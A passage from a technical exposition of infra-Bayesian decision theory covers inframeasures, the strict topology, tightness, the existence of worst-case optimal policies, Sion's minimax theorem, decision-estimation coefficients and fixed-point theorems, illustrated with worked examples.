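As k grows, the step functions fₖ decrease to 0 and the step functions gₖ increase to 1. Continuity from above therefore requires ψ(fₖ) to fall to ψ(0), and continuity from below requires ψ(gₖ) to rise to ψ(1). The infimum meets the first requirement but not the second. The limit inferior meets neither, since it gives every fₖ the value 1 and every gₖ the value 0.

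The 2020 definition would have excluded both functionals because it required compact almost-support. The limit inferior is therefore a counterexample to duality from the four basic properties alone, but it doesn't refute duality for functionals that also have compact almost-support. It did show that the published proof was wrong, because the proof didn't use compact almost-support, which excludes the counterexample, at the step that needed it.

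### The strict topology

The Hahn–Banach theorem produces linear functionals that are continuous in whatever topology we put on the payoffs. The 2020 proof used uniform convergence, in which fₙ approaches f if the largest difference between them tends to 0. This choice is harmless on a compact space, where, by the Riesz representation theorem, every linear functional continuous in this sense is an integral against a countably additive measure, possibly signed. On the natural numbers, which are not compact, some of these functionals are only finitely additive, such as the limits described above.

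Diffractor replaces uniform convergence with strict convergence. A sequence of payoffs fₙ converges strictly to f if it converges uniformly on every compact set and the fₙ are all bounded by a single constant. Strict convergence is exactly the condition needed for the expectation of fₙ under Pₙ to converge to the expectation of f under P whenever Pₙ converges weakly to P.

Both halves of the definition are needed. To see why the payoffs need a common bound, suppose fₙ pays n at the number n and 0 elsewhere, while Pₙ puts probability 1/n on n and the rest on 0. On every finite set the payoffs are eventually 0, but their expectations stay at 1 because the payoffs have no common bound. Even with a common bound, convergence at every point is not enough. Let fₙ be a continuous spike on [0, 1] with height 1 at 1/n, narrow enough that the spikes tend to 0 at every point, and let Pₙ be the point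 mass at 1/n. The point masses converge to the one at 0, yet every expectation is 1. The spikes don't converge uniformly on [0, 1], which is compact.

The step functions fₖ converge to 0 strictly, because they vanish on any given finite set once k is large, but not uniformly, because each equals 1 somewhere. If a linear functional is continuous under strict convergence, the weight it assigns to the tail must therefore go to 0 as k grows, which is how the strict topology restores countable additivity.

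With this topology, Diffractor restores the duality by showing that a functional with the four basic properties is an infimum over a set of a-measures if and only if it is continuous from above. To see that such an infimum ψ is continuous from above, suppose payoffs hₖ descend at every point to h, and take an a-measure (m, b) in the set with m(h) + b within ε of ψ(h). By countable additivity, m(hₖ) converges to m(h), so ψ(hₖ) is eventually below ψ(h) + 2ε. By monotonicity, it is also at least ψ(h).

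The descent has to be pointwise. On [0, 1], the payoffs max(0, 1 − kx) descend, as k grows, to a function that is 1 at 0 and 0 elsewhere. The largest continuous function below all of them is the zero function, but the point mass at 0 gives each of them expectation 1. Requiring their expectations to fall to zero would therefore exclude that point mass, which would be absurd.

### Five equivalent conditions

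Continuity from above says that some set of a-measures represents the functional. Continuity from below limits how large that set can be. Diffractor's continuity–compactness theorem states that for a functional with the four basic properties, the following are equivalent:

- It has compact almost-support: for every ε and every bound B, there is a compact set such that payoffs that stay between −B and B and agree on the set have values within ε of each other.
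- A set of a-measures represents it, and it is continuous from below.
- It is continuous in the strict topology.
- A set of a-measures represents it, and strictly convergent payoffs have convergent values.
- A set of a-measures represents it, and for each bound on b, the minimal a-measures within that bound form a set with compact closure. (An a-measure is minimal if no smaller b would keep it in the set.)

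Diffractor then requires inframeasures, by definition, to be continuous in the strict topology. The third and fourth conditions differ because the strict topology isn't metrizable in general, so checking convergent sequences may not detect every discontinuity.

This version of compact almost-support is weaker than the one from 2020, because its compact set may depend on the payoff bound B. An example is the functional ψ(f) = inf {f(n) + n}, for n = 0, 1, 2, …. The agent considers every number possible, but b grows with n. If payoffs lie between −B and B, the number 0 gives at most B, while any n above 2B gives more than B. Only the numbers up to 2B can affect the value, and they form a compact set. The 2020 condition fails, because for any finite set, a low enough payoff outside it would determine the value. The fifth condition holds, because only finitely many point masses have b below any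 given bound.

For credal sets on the natural numbers, we can prove the link with tightness directly. Suppose every distribution in the set gives a finite set K probability at least 1 − ε/(2B). Then any two payoffs that agree on K and stay between −B and B have expectations within ε of each other under every distribution, so their worst-case values are also within ε. Conversely, suppose K is an almost-support, and consider a bet that loses 1 outside K and pays 0 on K. The bet's worst-case value is within ε of 0, and it equals minus the highest probability that the set allows for outcomes outside K, so that probability is at most ε.

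A credal set therefore qualifies exactly when the bet on n ≤ k becomes nearly as good as a certain payoff of 1 as k grows. The table applies this test to some common ways of expressing ignorance. The coin-toss distribution is the distribution of the number of fair coin tosses up to the first head.

| What the agent allows | Value of a bet on n > k | Value of a bet on n ≤ k |
|---|---|---|
| Any distribution with mean at most 10 | 0 | At least 1 − 10/k |
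| Any distribution within one bit of relative entropy of the coin-toss distribution | At most 2⁻ᵏ | At least 1 − 2/k |
| The coin-toss distribution with weight 95% and anything else with weight 5% | 0.95 × 2⁻ᵏ | 0.95 × (1 − 2⁻ᵏ) |
| Any distribution | 0 | 0 |
| Any finitely additive distribution that gives finite sets probability 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two sets qualify. Relative entropy measures how strongly data from one distribution would count against another. If the coin-toss distribution gives an event probability 2⁻ᵏ and another distribution gives it probability q, the relative entropy of the second distribution with respect to the first is at least qk − 1 bits. A limit of one bit therefore keeps q at or below 2/k, so every distribution in the set gives the numbers up to 200 a probability of at least 99%.

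The third set, a standard model in robust statistics, is not tight. The unspecified 5% of the probability can fall on arbitrarily large numbers, so the bet on n ≤ k is worth at most 0.95 for any k, even though n is certain to be finite. An agent could keep the 5% and make the set tight by requiring that part to have a mean of at most, say, 1,000, but it would then have to choose that bound.

Partial information can lead to the same difficulty. If an agent knows only that n is even, the largest credal set consistent with its knowledge contains every distribution on the even numbers, which is not tight. If it knows only that n has at most six digits, n has finitely many possible values, so the credal set is compact. *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory* gives a general condition for deducing an inframeasure on a function's inputs from one on its outputs. The function should be proper, meaning that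 the preimage of every compact set is compact. The number of digits is a proper function of n, but parity is not, because infinitely many numbers are even.

The proofs for *Infra-Topology* run to 115 pages, and Diffractor offers them only on request. The calculations on the natural numbers don't depend on these proofs, and closely related results have published proofs in mathematical finance.

### Continuity from below in finance

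A convex risk measure assigns each financial position f the capital ρ(f) that would make it acceptable. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex Measures of Risk and Trading Constraints*, study such measures, and −ρ is a concave monotone functional of the kind discussed here. It has the form

−ρ(f) = inf {E_Q[f] + α(Q)},

where Q ranges over distributions and α(Q) is a penalty that makes some of them count for less. The penalty does the work of b in an a-measure.

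In this theory, continuity from below implies continuity from above. If payoffs hₖ decrease to h, then 2h − hₖ increases to h, and h is halfway between the two. By concavity, ψ(h) is at least the average of ψ(hₖ) and ψ(2h − hₖ). Continuity from below makes ψ(2h − hₖ) tend to ψ(h), so the limit of ψ(hₖ) can't exceed ψ(h). The same argument applies to inframeasures, which explains why the limit inferior fails both kinds of continuity and why no functional of this kind fails only continuity from above.

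*Law Invariant Risk Measures Have the Fatou Property* (Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi, 2006) proves a counterpart of the fifth condition. The result assumes a fixed reference distribution and applies to risk measures that countably additive distributions can represent. Such a risk measure is continuous from below exactly when, for every c, the distributions with penalty at most c form a weakly compact set. It is also continuous from below exactly when every position has a worst-case distribution. Here "weakly compact" has the stronger sense from monotone continuity, because positions need not be continuous.

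Expected shortfall at the 1% level, which averages the worst 1% of outcomes, satisfies the condition. Suppose a position loses 1 if the first head takes more than k tosses. For k of at least 7, the required capital is 100 × 2⁻ᵏ, which is about 0.1 for k = 10 and 0.006 for k = 14. A regulator that demanded capital for the worst possible outcome would require 1 for every k.

### Compact sets of inframeasures

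An agent may also be uncertain which inframeasure to use, or may need a limit of a sequence of them. Diffractor says that inframeasures ψₙ converge to ψ if ψₙ(fₙ) converges to ψ(f) whenever fₙ converges strictly to f. With this notion of convergence, the inframeasures over a Polish space themselves form a Polish space, and those over a compact space form a compact one. (Both statements include an extra point at infinity, which assigns every payoff the value ∞.)

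The metric proposed in 2020 didn't match this convergence, even with only two outcomes. Let ψₙ(f) be the smaller of f(0) and f(1) + n. For any fixed payoff f, this equals f(0) once n is large enough. The old metric compared the values that ψₙ and its limit give each payoff, divided the difference by the payoff's size or steepness when either exceeded 1, and took the largest result. With a payoff of M at outcome 0 and −M at outcome 1, letting M grow shows that the distance stays close to 1 for every n. The corrected metric divides by the square of the size instead, so the distance is 1/n for n ≥ 2 and tends to 0.

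By the infra-Prokhorov theorem, a set of inframeasures whose values ψ(0) have a common upper bound is compact exactly when it is closed and, for every ε and every payoff bound B, a single compact set of outcomes is an almost-support for all its members. When every member is an ordinary distribution, the almost-support condition reduces to tightness.

For example, each credal set "mean at most c", for c between 1 and 10, determines an inframeasure, and every distribution in these sets gives the numbers below 1,000 a probability of at least 99%. If c can be any number, each inframeasure still has compact almost-support, but no single finite set has probability at least 99% under all the distributions. The union of the credal sets then contains every point mass, and the agent's worst-case value is again the infimum. Complete ignorance about which belief in a collection to use can therefore be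 unacceptable even when each belief is acceptable.

### Payoffs restricted to [0, 1]

Defining an inframeasure only for payoffs between 0 and 1, where utilities often lie, loses information. Suppose the set of a-measures contains every point mass on the natural numbers and the zero measure, all with b = 0. The zero measure represents a case in which the payoff makes no difference. Every payoff in [0, 1] has value 0, and this constant functional is continuous in every sense. For a general bounded payoff f, however, the value is the smaller of 0 and the infimum of f. A payoff of −1 above k and 0 elsewhere therefore has value −1 for every k, although these payoffs converge strictly to 0 as k grows. Restricting payoffs to [0, 1] hides the fact that the set of point masses is not tight.

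Diffractor reports that the duality still holds under this restriction, as does the equivalence between strict continuity and continuity from below with a representation. Some of the other equivalences in the five-way theorem fail. The proof of the infra-Prokhorov theorem no longer works, and Diffractor doesn't know whether the restricted inframeasures form a Polish space. They do under the additional condition of cohomogeneity, which for minimal a-measures means that the total mass of m plus b is 1.

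For ordinary credal sets, restricting payoffs to [0, 1] loses no generality. We can turn any bounded payoff into one in [0, 1] by adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, then use the rule ψ(af + c) = aψ(f) + c to convert the value back.

### Infinite processes

An agent that acts indefinitely needs an inframeasure over infinite histories, which it can build one step at a time. Suppose it has an inframeasure over the next observation for each finite history. It can then value a payoff that depends on two observations by finding the worst case for the second given the first, and then the worst case for the first. It can repeat this for any finite number of steps.

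The infinite case needs a compact set of histories that holds nearly everything of importance. We can construct one by allowing half the error at the first step, a quarter at the second and so on, as we did for families of ordinary distributions. For example, if the agent knows only that each observation is a natural number whose mean, given the past, is at most 10, then the successive observations all stay below the respective limits 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, … with probability at least 99%, whatever their distributions.

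The bounds may depend on past observations. If the conditional mean is at most ten times the previous observation, a first observation below 2,000 limits the next mean to 20,000, and the second observation is then below 8 million with probability at least 99.75%. For each compact set of histories, the construction requires a compact set that contains the next observation with probability as close to 1 as desired, under every history in the set and every probability the agent holds. The agent can then choose the compact sets one at a time, each based on the earlier ones.

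*Less Basic Inframeasure Theory* values a payoff that depends on the whole history by truncating it after n steps, assuming the worst continuation within fixed compact sets, and then letting n grow. The limit does not depend on the choice of compact sets. Taking the worst case over all continuations can fail because the truncated payoff may be discontinuous. For example, suppose the observations x and y are real numbers and the payoff is −max(0, 1 − |xy − 1|), which is continuous and lies between −1 and 0. If x is 0, the payoff is 0 for every y. For any other x, choosing y = 1/x makes the payoff −1, so the worst case over all y jumps at x = 0. If y is restricted to a compact interval, the worst case varies continuously with x.

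The 2020 construction assumed that every inframeasure in the process assigns each constant payoff its own value. A later proof allows an inframeasure to assign a constant payoff a higher value, provided that the inframeasures are 1-Lipschitz and share almost-supports on compact sets of histories. It also allows the value of a payoff to jump as the history varies, as long as the value at a limit history is never above the limit of the values at the histories approaching it. Under these assumptions, the inframeasure over infinite histories exists and has compact almost-support.

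## Does an agent that plans for the worst case still have a best policy?

An agent that judges each policy by its highest expected loss has a best policy whenever it has finitely many actions and its loss is bounded and continuous. This holds even if each observation can be any natural number and the agent's credal sets are not tight. The published proof for infra-Bayesian agents covers only finite sets of observations. It uses compactness in six places, but only the compactness of the space of policies is necessary.

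### The proof for finitely many observations

The loss L gives every infinite history a number between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a crisp causal law, a set of environments with no probabilities assigned to them. A law Λ and a policy π determine Λ(π), the smallest credal set containing the distributions over histories that π produces in those environments. The worst-case loss of π under Λ is its highest expected loss over Λ(π). An agent that is unsure which law holds has a prior over countably many laws and averages the worst-case losses using that prior. An infra-Bayes optimal policy minimises this average.

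For example, suppose an urn holds 100 balls, and the agent gives probability 0.8 to the law that at most 25 are red and 0.2 to the law that at most 25 are black. It loses 1 if it bets on the wrong colour. The worst-case expected loss from betting on black is 0.25 under the first law and 1 under the second, which averages 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. The average for betting on red is 0.85, so black is the better bet.

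The proof shows that the average worst-case loss is a continuous function of the policy. Since the policy space is compact, this function has a minimum. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* derives the compactness from Tychonoff's theorem when the sets of actions and observations are finite. The Bayesian argument in *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* has the same outline, but it doesn't take a maximum over distributions because each policy produces only one.

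Because the space of histories is compact, every credal set Λ(π) is compact. Since Λ(π) is compact and expected loss is continuous in the distribution, some distribution in Λ(π) attains the worst case.

The proof then shows that similar policies have similar credal sets. We measure the difference between two credal sets by their Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any member of either set lies from the other set. Suppose policies πₙ converge to π. There are finitely many histories of up to t steps, so for large enough n, πₙ and π choose the same action after every one of them. If we group infinite histories by their first t steps, the two policies give each group the same probability in any given environment, and histories in the same group lie within γᵗ of each other. So the expectation of any function that changes no faster than distance differs by at most γᵗ between the two policies.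 The same bound holds for every environment in the law, so the credal sets are also within γᵗ of each other.

The number of classes doesn't affect the bound, because their probabilities always add up to 1. Finiteness matters because it provides one n that works for all histories of up to t steps.

The published proof also lets the loss function vary continuously with the policy. It uses the compactness of the policy space again to show that this dependence is uniformly continuous, so replacing πₙ's loss function with π's changes expected losses very little. Continuity at π would be enough, since the proof compares the πₙ only with π.

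We still have to show that the worst-case loss V is continuous, which takes two inequalities. For a fixed loss function, let m be a worst-case distribution in Λ(π). Since the credal sets Λ(πₙ) converge to Λ(π), we can choose a distribution mₙ from each Λ(πₙ) so that mₙ converges to m. The expected loss under mₙ tends to V(π), and V(πₙ) is at least that expected loss, so the limit of V(πₙ) cannot be below V(π).

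To show that the limit cannot be above V(π) either, the proof uses a worst-case distribution from each Λ(πₙ), along a subsequence where V(πₙ) approaches its highest limiting value. By compactness, a further subsequence of these distributions converges. Its limit lies in Λ(π) because the credal sets converge and Λ(π) is closed, so V(π) is at least that highest limiting value.

Averaging over laws preserves continuity, because losses are at most 1 and finitely many laws have nearly all the prior probability. A best policy therefore exists, and the set of best policies is closed. A minimum on a compact space requires only lower semicontinuity, the inequality that prevents the values of policies converging to π from having a limit below V(π). We use the convergent subsequence of worst-case distributions only to prove the opposite inequality.

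### When the first observation can be any number

Suppose the agent observes a number k = 0, 1, 2, … and then answers either well, with loss 0, or badly, with loss 1. The law contains one environment for each k, in which the agent is certain to observe k. Let πₙ be the policy that answers well to numbers below n and badly to all others. Its worst-case loss is 1, because it answers badly in the environment where the agent observes n. As n grows, these policies converge in the product topology to the policy that always answers well, whose worst-case loss is 0. The worst-case loss is therefore not continuous in this topology.

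This jump appears only when all the environments are considered together. In the environment that shows k, the loss of πₙ is 0 once n exceeds k, but no n exceeds every k. An agent with a single prior avoids the problem. If the prior gives k probability 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, for instance, the expected loss of πₙ is 2⁻ⁿ, which tends to 0.

There may also be no worst case. Suppose the loss is 1 − 1/(k+1) for a good answer to k and still 1 for a bad answer. An agent that always answers well loses 0, ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on in the successive environments. The supremum of these losses is 1, but the agent's expected loss is below 1 under every distribution over k. We can still define the worst-case loss as the supremum, as we do in the table.

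| What the proof uses | With any natural number as an observation | Is it needed for a best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Compact space of policies | Still holds in the product topology | Yes |
| Compact space of histories | Fails | No |
| A distribution that attains the worst case | May not exist | No |
| Loss functions that vary uniformly continuously with the policy | Still holds | No |
| Converging policies that eventually agree after all histories of up to t steps | Fails | No |
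| A convergent subsequence of worst-case distributions | Fails, because mass can escape | No |

### Why a best policy still exists

The following derivation assumes finitely many actions, countably many possible observations and a fixed, bounded, continuous loss function. It starts with a single environment μ and policies πₙ that converge to π. After any given finite history, πₙ chooses the same action as π once n is large enough. The probability of any given finite history in μ is therefore also the same under πₙ as under π once n is large enough.

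This implies the distributions over infinite histories converge weakly. Every open set of infinite histories is a countable union of disjoint pieces, each containing all the histories with a particular beginning. Finitely many pieces hold all but ε of the set's probability under π, and those pieces eventually have the same probabilities under πₙ. The set's probability under π is therefore at most the limit inferior of its probabilities under πₙ, and this condition on every open set is equivalent to weak convergence. So the expected loss in μ, written ℓ(μ, π), is a continuous function of π.

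Now let V(π) be the supremum of ℓ(μ, π) over all environments in the law. For every μ,

V(πₙ) ≥ ℓ(μ, πₙ), and ℓ(μ, πₙ) converges to ℓ(μ, π).

The limit of V(πₙ) is therefore at least ℓ(μ, π) for every μ, so it is at least the supremum over μ, which is V(π). This means V is lower semicontinuous, as is any supremum of continuous functions. V therefore attains its minimum on the compact space of policies, so a best policy exists.

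The argument works for any set of environments, including infinite sets and sets that allow mass to escape. Replacing the resulting distributions with the smallest credal set that contains them does not change the supremum. The argument also extends to a prior over countably many laws, because a weighted sum of nonnegative lower semicontinuous functions is lower semicontinuous. In the example with free good answers, the jump from 1 to 0 is harmless because the limit policy is better than the policies that approach it.

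The loss function only needs to be lower semicontinuous and bounded below. An undiscounted agent that cares only about avoiding disaster therefore has a best policy when it plans for the worst case, whichever environments it considers possible.

The argument also works for regret, the amount by which a policy's loss exceeds that of the best policy for the true environment. The lowest achievable loss in each environment does not depend on the policy, so subtracting it from ℓ(μ, π) leaves a continuous function of the policy. Some policy therefore minimises the highest regret.

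### What a best policy may lack

Without continuity, a policy that closely resembles the best one can be very bad. An agent that answers the first million numbers well and all others badly has a worst-case loss of 1. If the agent's law instead limits the mean of the number to at most 10, Markov's inequality bounds the same policy's worst-case loss by 10/1,000,000, or 0.00001. A best policy can exist without tightness (or compact almost-support, for general inframeasures), but tightness lets an agent approximate one with a finite plan.

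A best policy may also do worse than another policy in every environment. If a good answer to k has a loss of 1 − 1/(k+1) and a bad answer has a loss of 1, every policy has a worst-case loss of 1. Always answering badly is then a best policy, even though always answering well has a lower loss in every environment. Bounding the mean of k by 10 would remove this tie. The worst-case loss from always answering well would then be 10/11, or about 0.91, which occurs when k is certain to be 10, while always answering badly would still have a loss of 1.

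An agent could break such ties by discarding dominated policies, meaning those for which some other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This works only if some best policy is undominated. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (2018) treats each decision as a gamble, a payoff that depends on the unknown state. If the set of available gambles is weakly compact, some decisions are undominated, though the paper notes that this condition is not necessary.

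The number example with free good answers shows why the condition is not necessary. In the usual weak topology, bounded gambles converge only if their expectations converge under every finitely additive distribution. Under a finitely additive distribution that gives every finite set probability 0, each πₙ has expected loss 1, while always answering well has expected loss 0. The losses of the πₙ therefore have no weakly convergent subsequence, so the condition fails even though no policy dominates always answering well.

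If the law contains countably many environments, semicontinuity gives an undominated best policy directly. The policies with the lowest worst-case loss form a closed subset of the compact policy space. If we give every environment a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, some policy in this subset has the lowest weighted average loss. No policy dominates it, because a dominating policy would also be in the subset and would have a lower weighted average loss.

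### Where the argument stops

With infinitely many actions, even an agent that knows its environment may have no best policy, as in the game where naming a positive integer n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n. A compact set of actions guarantees a best policy only if the expected loss in each environment is also lower semicontinuous in the policy.

The guarantee of a best policy also depends on judging policies by their worst case rather than their best. Suppose that for each k = 1, 2, 3, … there is an environment in which choosing a in [0, 1] gives a loss of a/2 plus the larger of 0 and 1 − ka. A pessimist expects the environment with k = 1, where the loss is 1 − a/2, and chooses a = 1. An optimist judges each choice by its lowest possible loss, which is a/2 for every positive a but 1 for a = 0. The optimist has no best choice, because any positive a can be improved by choosing a smaller one. An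 infimum of continuous functions is upper semicontinuous, which doesn't guarantee a minimum.

Uncountably many observations cause a different problem. Suppose the first observation is uniformly distributed on [0, 1]. A policy that answers badly to only finitely many numbers has expected loss 0, while the policy that answers badly to every number has expected loss 1. In the product topology, policies of the first kind come arbitrarily close to the second, because a neighbourhood of a policy constrains actions after only finitely many histories. Expected loss is therefore not lower semicontinuous, even in this one environment. An existence proof would need another topology on policies or an argument that doesn't use a topology.

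The derivation also assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions, not to the policy itself. Infra-Bayesian theory allows hypotheses in which a predictor reads the policy. Suppose a predictor reads the policy, then either puts a prize in a box or leaves the box empty, and the agent immediately sees the result. If the agent would press a button n steps after seeing a prize, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, the predictor includes the prize with probability 1 − 1/(n+1). If the agent would never press, nothing is known about what the predictor does. The loss is 0 with a prize and 1 without. Planning to press after n steps has worst-case loss 1/(n+1), which decreases as n grows, but planning never to press has worst-case loss 1. There is therefore no best policy, even though there are only two actions and two observations and the policy space is compact.

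The original infra-Bayesian existence theorem excludes this predictor by requiring the credal set to vary continuously with the policy, so choices in the very distant future can have only a small influence on the present. A later formulation requires only that the worst-case utility be lower semicontinuous in the policy. *proofs theorem 4* establishes this property for hypotheses built up one step at a time. Lower semicontinuity does not guarantee a best policy for an agent that maximises utility, because it allows utility to drop at a limit. The predictor example is lower semicontinuous if the utility is 1 with a prize and 0 without.

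### Does it matter who moves first?

In a worst-case calculation, the agent commits to a policy and an imagined opponent then chooses the environment. If the opponent committed first, the agent could do at least as well, because it could respond to that choice. When the two orders give the same value, the agent's worst-case loss equals the highest loss a Bayesian agent can face under any prior over environments.

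Sion's minimax theorem (1958) gives conditions for this. Let f(x, y) be the loss when the agent chooses x from a convex set X and the opponent chooses y from a convex set Y. Suppose that X is compact and that

- for each y, f is lower semicontinuous in x, and the choices x with loss at most c form a convex set for every c;
- for each x, f is upper semicontinuous in y, and the choices y with loss at least c form a convex set for every c.

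Then minₓ sup_y f(x, y) = sup_y minₓ f(x, y). By symmetry, the two orders also agree if Y is compact and X is not. Expected loss satisfies the convexity conditions when both sides can randomise, because it is linear in each side's probabilities.

For expected losses, it is enough for one side to be compact. To see why, suppose that for every x, some y gives a loss above c. For each y, the set of x with loss at most c is closed, and these sets have no point in common. Since X is compact, finitely many of them already have no point in common, so finitely many choices of y are enough to give every x a loss above c. A separation theorem in finite dimensions then gives a mixture of these choices under which every x has an expected loss of at least c, even if the opponent announces the mixture in advance.

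If neither side is compact, the two values can be as far apart as the payoffs allow. Suppose the agent and the opponent each choose a natural number, possibly at random, and the agent loses 1 unless its number is larger. If the agent announces its distribution first, the opponent can find a number that the agent will almost never exceed, because every probability distribution on the natural numbers is tight, so the agent cannot guarantee an expected loss below 1. If the opponent announces first, the agent can choose a number that almost always exceeds the opponent's and bring its expected loss as close to 0 as it likes.

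Limiting one player to the numbers from 1 to 100 removes the gap. If the opponent is limited, the agent names 101 and the value is 0 in either order. If the agent is limited, the opponent names 100 and the value is 1.

Adding ∞ to both players' choices also makes the two orders agree. Suppose ∞ beats every finite number, and the agent loses an amount c between 0 and 1 if both players name ∞. The conditions of Sion's theorem then hold for any such c. Both players name ∞, and the value of the game is c. This value comes entirely from the rule for a tie at ∞, which the original game does not contain.

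The integer game requires the agent to have infinitely many actions. With finitely many actions and countably many observations, the agent's deterministic policies form a compact space, and so do the probability distributions over them. Expected loss in each environment is continuous in these distributions, so Sion's theorem applies even if the opponent's set of environments is not compact. But there may be no hardest prior. For example, if a good answer to k has loss 1 − 1/(k+1), priors on larger and larger numbers bring the loss closer to 1, but no prior reaches it.

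This result requires randomisation that the environment can't predict. Suppose the agent chooses left or right, and the law contains two environments, one that gives a loss of 1 for left and one that does so for right. Every deterministic policy has a worst-case loss of 1, but under a prior that gives each environment probability ½, the lowest expected loss is ½. The two values differ because the space of deterministic policies, although compact, is not convex. A private coin toss reduces the worst-case loss to ½, which makes them equal. In infra-Bayesian theory, policies are usually deterministic and the output of a random number generator is treated as an observation, so that the theory can cover generators that the environment influences, but the exchange is then not guaranteed.

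### Two ways to price information

Sion's theorem also relates two measures of how hard it is to act well while learning. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A model M assigns each action a credal set over observations, and H is the class of models the agent considers. The agent has a current estimate, which is also a model, and chooses a distribution p over actions. For each M in H, two quantities matter:

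- R(M, p) is the highest reward that M guarantees for any action, minus the average reward that the estimate guarantees when the agent follows p.
- D(M, p) is the average squared distance from the estimate's credal set to M's when the agent follows p. It is small when nearly everything the estimate allows is also allowed by M, and large when the agent's observations are likely to tell them apart.

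The distance is the Hellinger distance, whose square lies between 0 (identical distributions) and 1 (distributions with no outcome in common).

The offset decision-estimation coefficient sets a price λ on information:

offset(λ) = min over p of max over M in H of [R(M, p) − λD(M, p)].

The fuzzy coefficient sets a limit ε² instead. An opponent gives the models nonnegative weights w(M) that add up to at most 1, and the weighted sum of D(M, p) may not exceed ε²:

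fuzzy(ε) = min over p of max over w of Σ w(M)R(M, p), subject to Σ w(M)D(M, p) ≤ ε².

If H is compact, Appel and Kosoy prove that

fuzzy(ε) = min over λ ≥ 0 of [max(offset(λ), 0) + λε²].

For example, suppose a safe action always gives a reward of ½. A risky action always gives 0 according to the estimate and one of two models, and always gives 1 according to the other, optimistic model. Let ε = 0.1. If the agent takes the risky action with probability 0.1, its average reward according to the estimate is 0.45, so R is 0.55 for the optimistic model and 0.05 for the other. D is 0.1 for the optimistic model and 0 for the other, so the limit of 0.01 lets the opponent put a weight of at most 0.1 on the optimistic model. The weighted sum of R is then 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1. No other probability of taking the risky action gives a lower value, so the fuzzy coefficient is 0.1. In the offset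 form, the best value of λ is 5. R − λD is then 0.05 for both models, and adding 5 × 0.01 gives 0.1 again.

To prove the equality, Appel and Kosoy first replace the limit on D by a penalty. For fixed p, the opponent's best value under the limit equals

max over w of min over λ ≥ 0 of [Σ w(M)R(M, p) − λ(Σ w(M)D(M, p) − ε²)],

because raising λ makes any violation of the limit arbitrarily costly. They then use Sion's theorem to exchange the maximum and the minimum. The prices λ ≥ 0 do not form a compact set, but the possible weights do when H is compact. After the exchange, the best weights are either a weight of 1 on a single model or 0 on all of them, which is where the 0 in max(offset(λ), 0) comes from.

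Their main text takes the minimum over λ > 0, while their appendix allows λ = 0. The appendix has the correct range, because if R is 0 for every model and every p, the expression being minimised equals λε², which attains its minimum only at λ = 0.

Without compactness or Sion's theorem, the fuzzy coefficient is still at most the infimum over λ, because moving second never hurts the opponent. That is enough to bound regret from above, since any single λ gives an upper bound on the fuzzy coefficient. In the example, λ = 4 gives 0.0625 + 0.04 = 0.1025, slightly above the true value of 0.1.

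The equality also holds for a non-compact H if ε is positive and we replace maxima and minima by suprema and infima. Setting λ to 1/ε² is enough to enforce the limit. If some weights exceed the limit, scaling them down to meet it gives the opponent at least as high a payoff as keeping them and incurring the penalty, because R is at most 1. We can therefore restrict λ to the interval from 0 to 1/ε² and apply Sion's theorem, using the compactness of that interval instead of H. However, if H is not compact, there may be no hardest model, only a sequence of models whose values approach the supremum.

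## Do the fixed points that agents rely on still exist?

Sion's theorem covers two players whose interests are exactly opposed. For other games, and for agents that predict themselves, existence proofs usually show that some map f has a fixed point, a point x with f(x) = x. In a game, f can take everyone's strategies and return each player's best reply to the others. Its fixed points are the Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. For an agent that predicts itself, f takes a prediction and returns what the agent would do if it believed that prediction.

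Many of these fixed points still exist in open-ended settings. Each one assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every sentence or every query, so it lies in a product of closed intervals, which is compact however many intervals it has. But such a fixed point may not be countably additive, and a fixed point that has to be an ordinary probability distribution on an infinite set may not exist.

### Four theorems and their limits

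| Theorem | Nonempty convex set | Map from the set to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Brouwer | Compact, in a Euclidean space | Continuous |
| Kakutani | Compact, in a Euclidean space | Set-valued, with nonempty convex values and a closed graph |
| Schauder | Closed, in a complete normed space | Continuous, with all its values in one compact subset |
| Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg | Compact, in a locally convex Hausdorff space | Set-valued, with nonempty convex values and a closed graph |

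A set-valued map F assigns each point x a set F(x), and x is a fixed point of F if it belongs to F(x). Games need such maps because a player may have several equally good replies. In a metric space, F has a closed graph if y belongs to F(x) whenever xₙ converges to x, yₙ converges to y and every yₙ belongs to F(xₙ). Locally convex spaces include every product of copies of the real line, so the last theorem applies to a product of infinitely many intervals.

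The map from x to x + 1 on the real line is continuous but has no fixed point. The line is closed and convex, but not compact. Convexity and continuity matter too. A quarter turn of a circle is continuous and the circle is compact, but the circle is not convex and the turn has no fixed point. Continuity fails for an agent that defies predictions by outputting 1 if the predicted probability of a 1 is at most ½, and 0 otherwise. The map from the predicted probability to the actual probability jumps at ½ and has no fixed point. If the agent may output 1 with any probability when the prediction is exactly ½, the map becomes set-valued with a closed graph, and ½ is a fixed point.

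In infinitely many dimensions, even a closed, bounded and convex set can lack fixed points. Take the unit ball of the space of square-summable sequences, and let

f(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = (√(1 − ‖x‖²), x₁, x₂, …).

This map is continuous, and the squared norm of f(x) is (1 − ‖x‖²) + ‖x‖² = 1. A fixed point would therefore have norm 1, which makes its first coordinate √(1 − 1) = 0. Each later coordinate equals the one before it, so every coordinate is 0, which contradicts the norm being 1.

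Finite approximations of f have fixed points, but these don't converge to a fixed point of f. If we keep only the first n coordinates, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point, and each of its coordinates is 1/√(n + 1). For n = 99, each coordinate is 0.1 and the squared norm is 0.99. As n grows, every coordinate tends to 0 while the norm tends to 1, much as probability escapes along a sequence of distributions. These points are nearly fixed in the full space, where f moves the point for n = 99 by only 0.1. The map x + 1 doesn't have even approximate fixed points, because it moves every point by 1.

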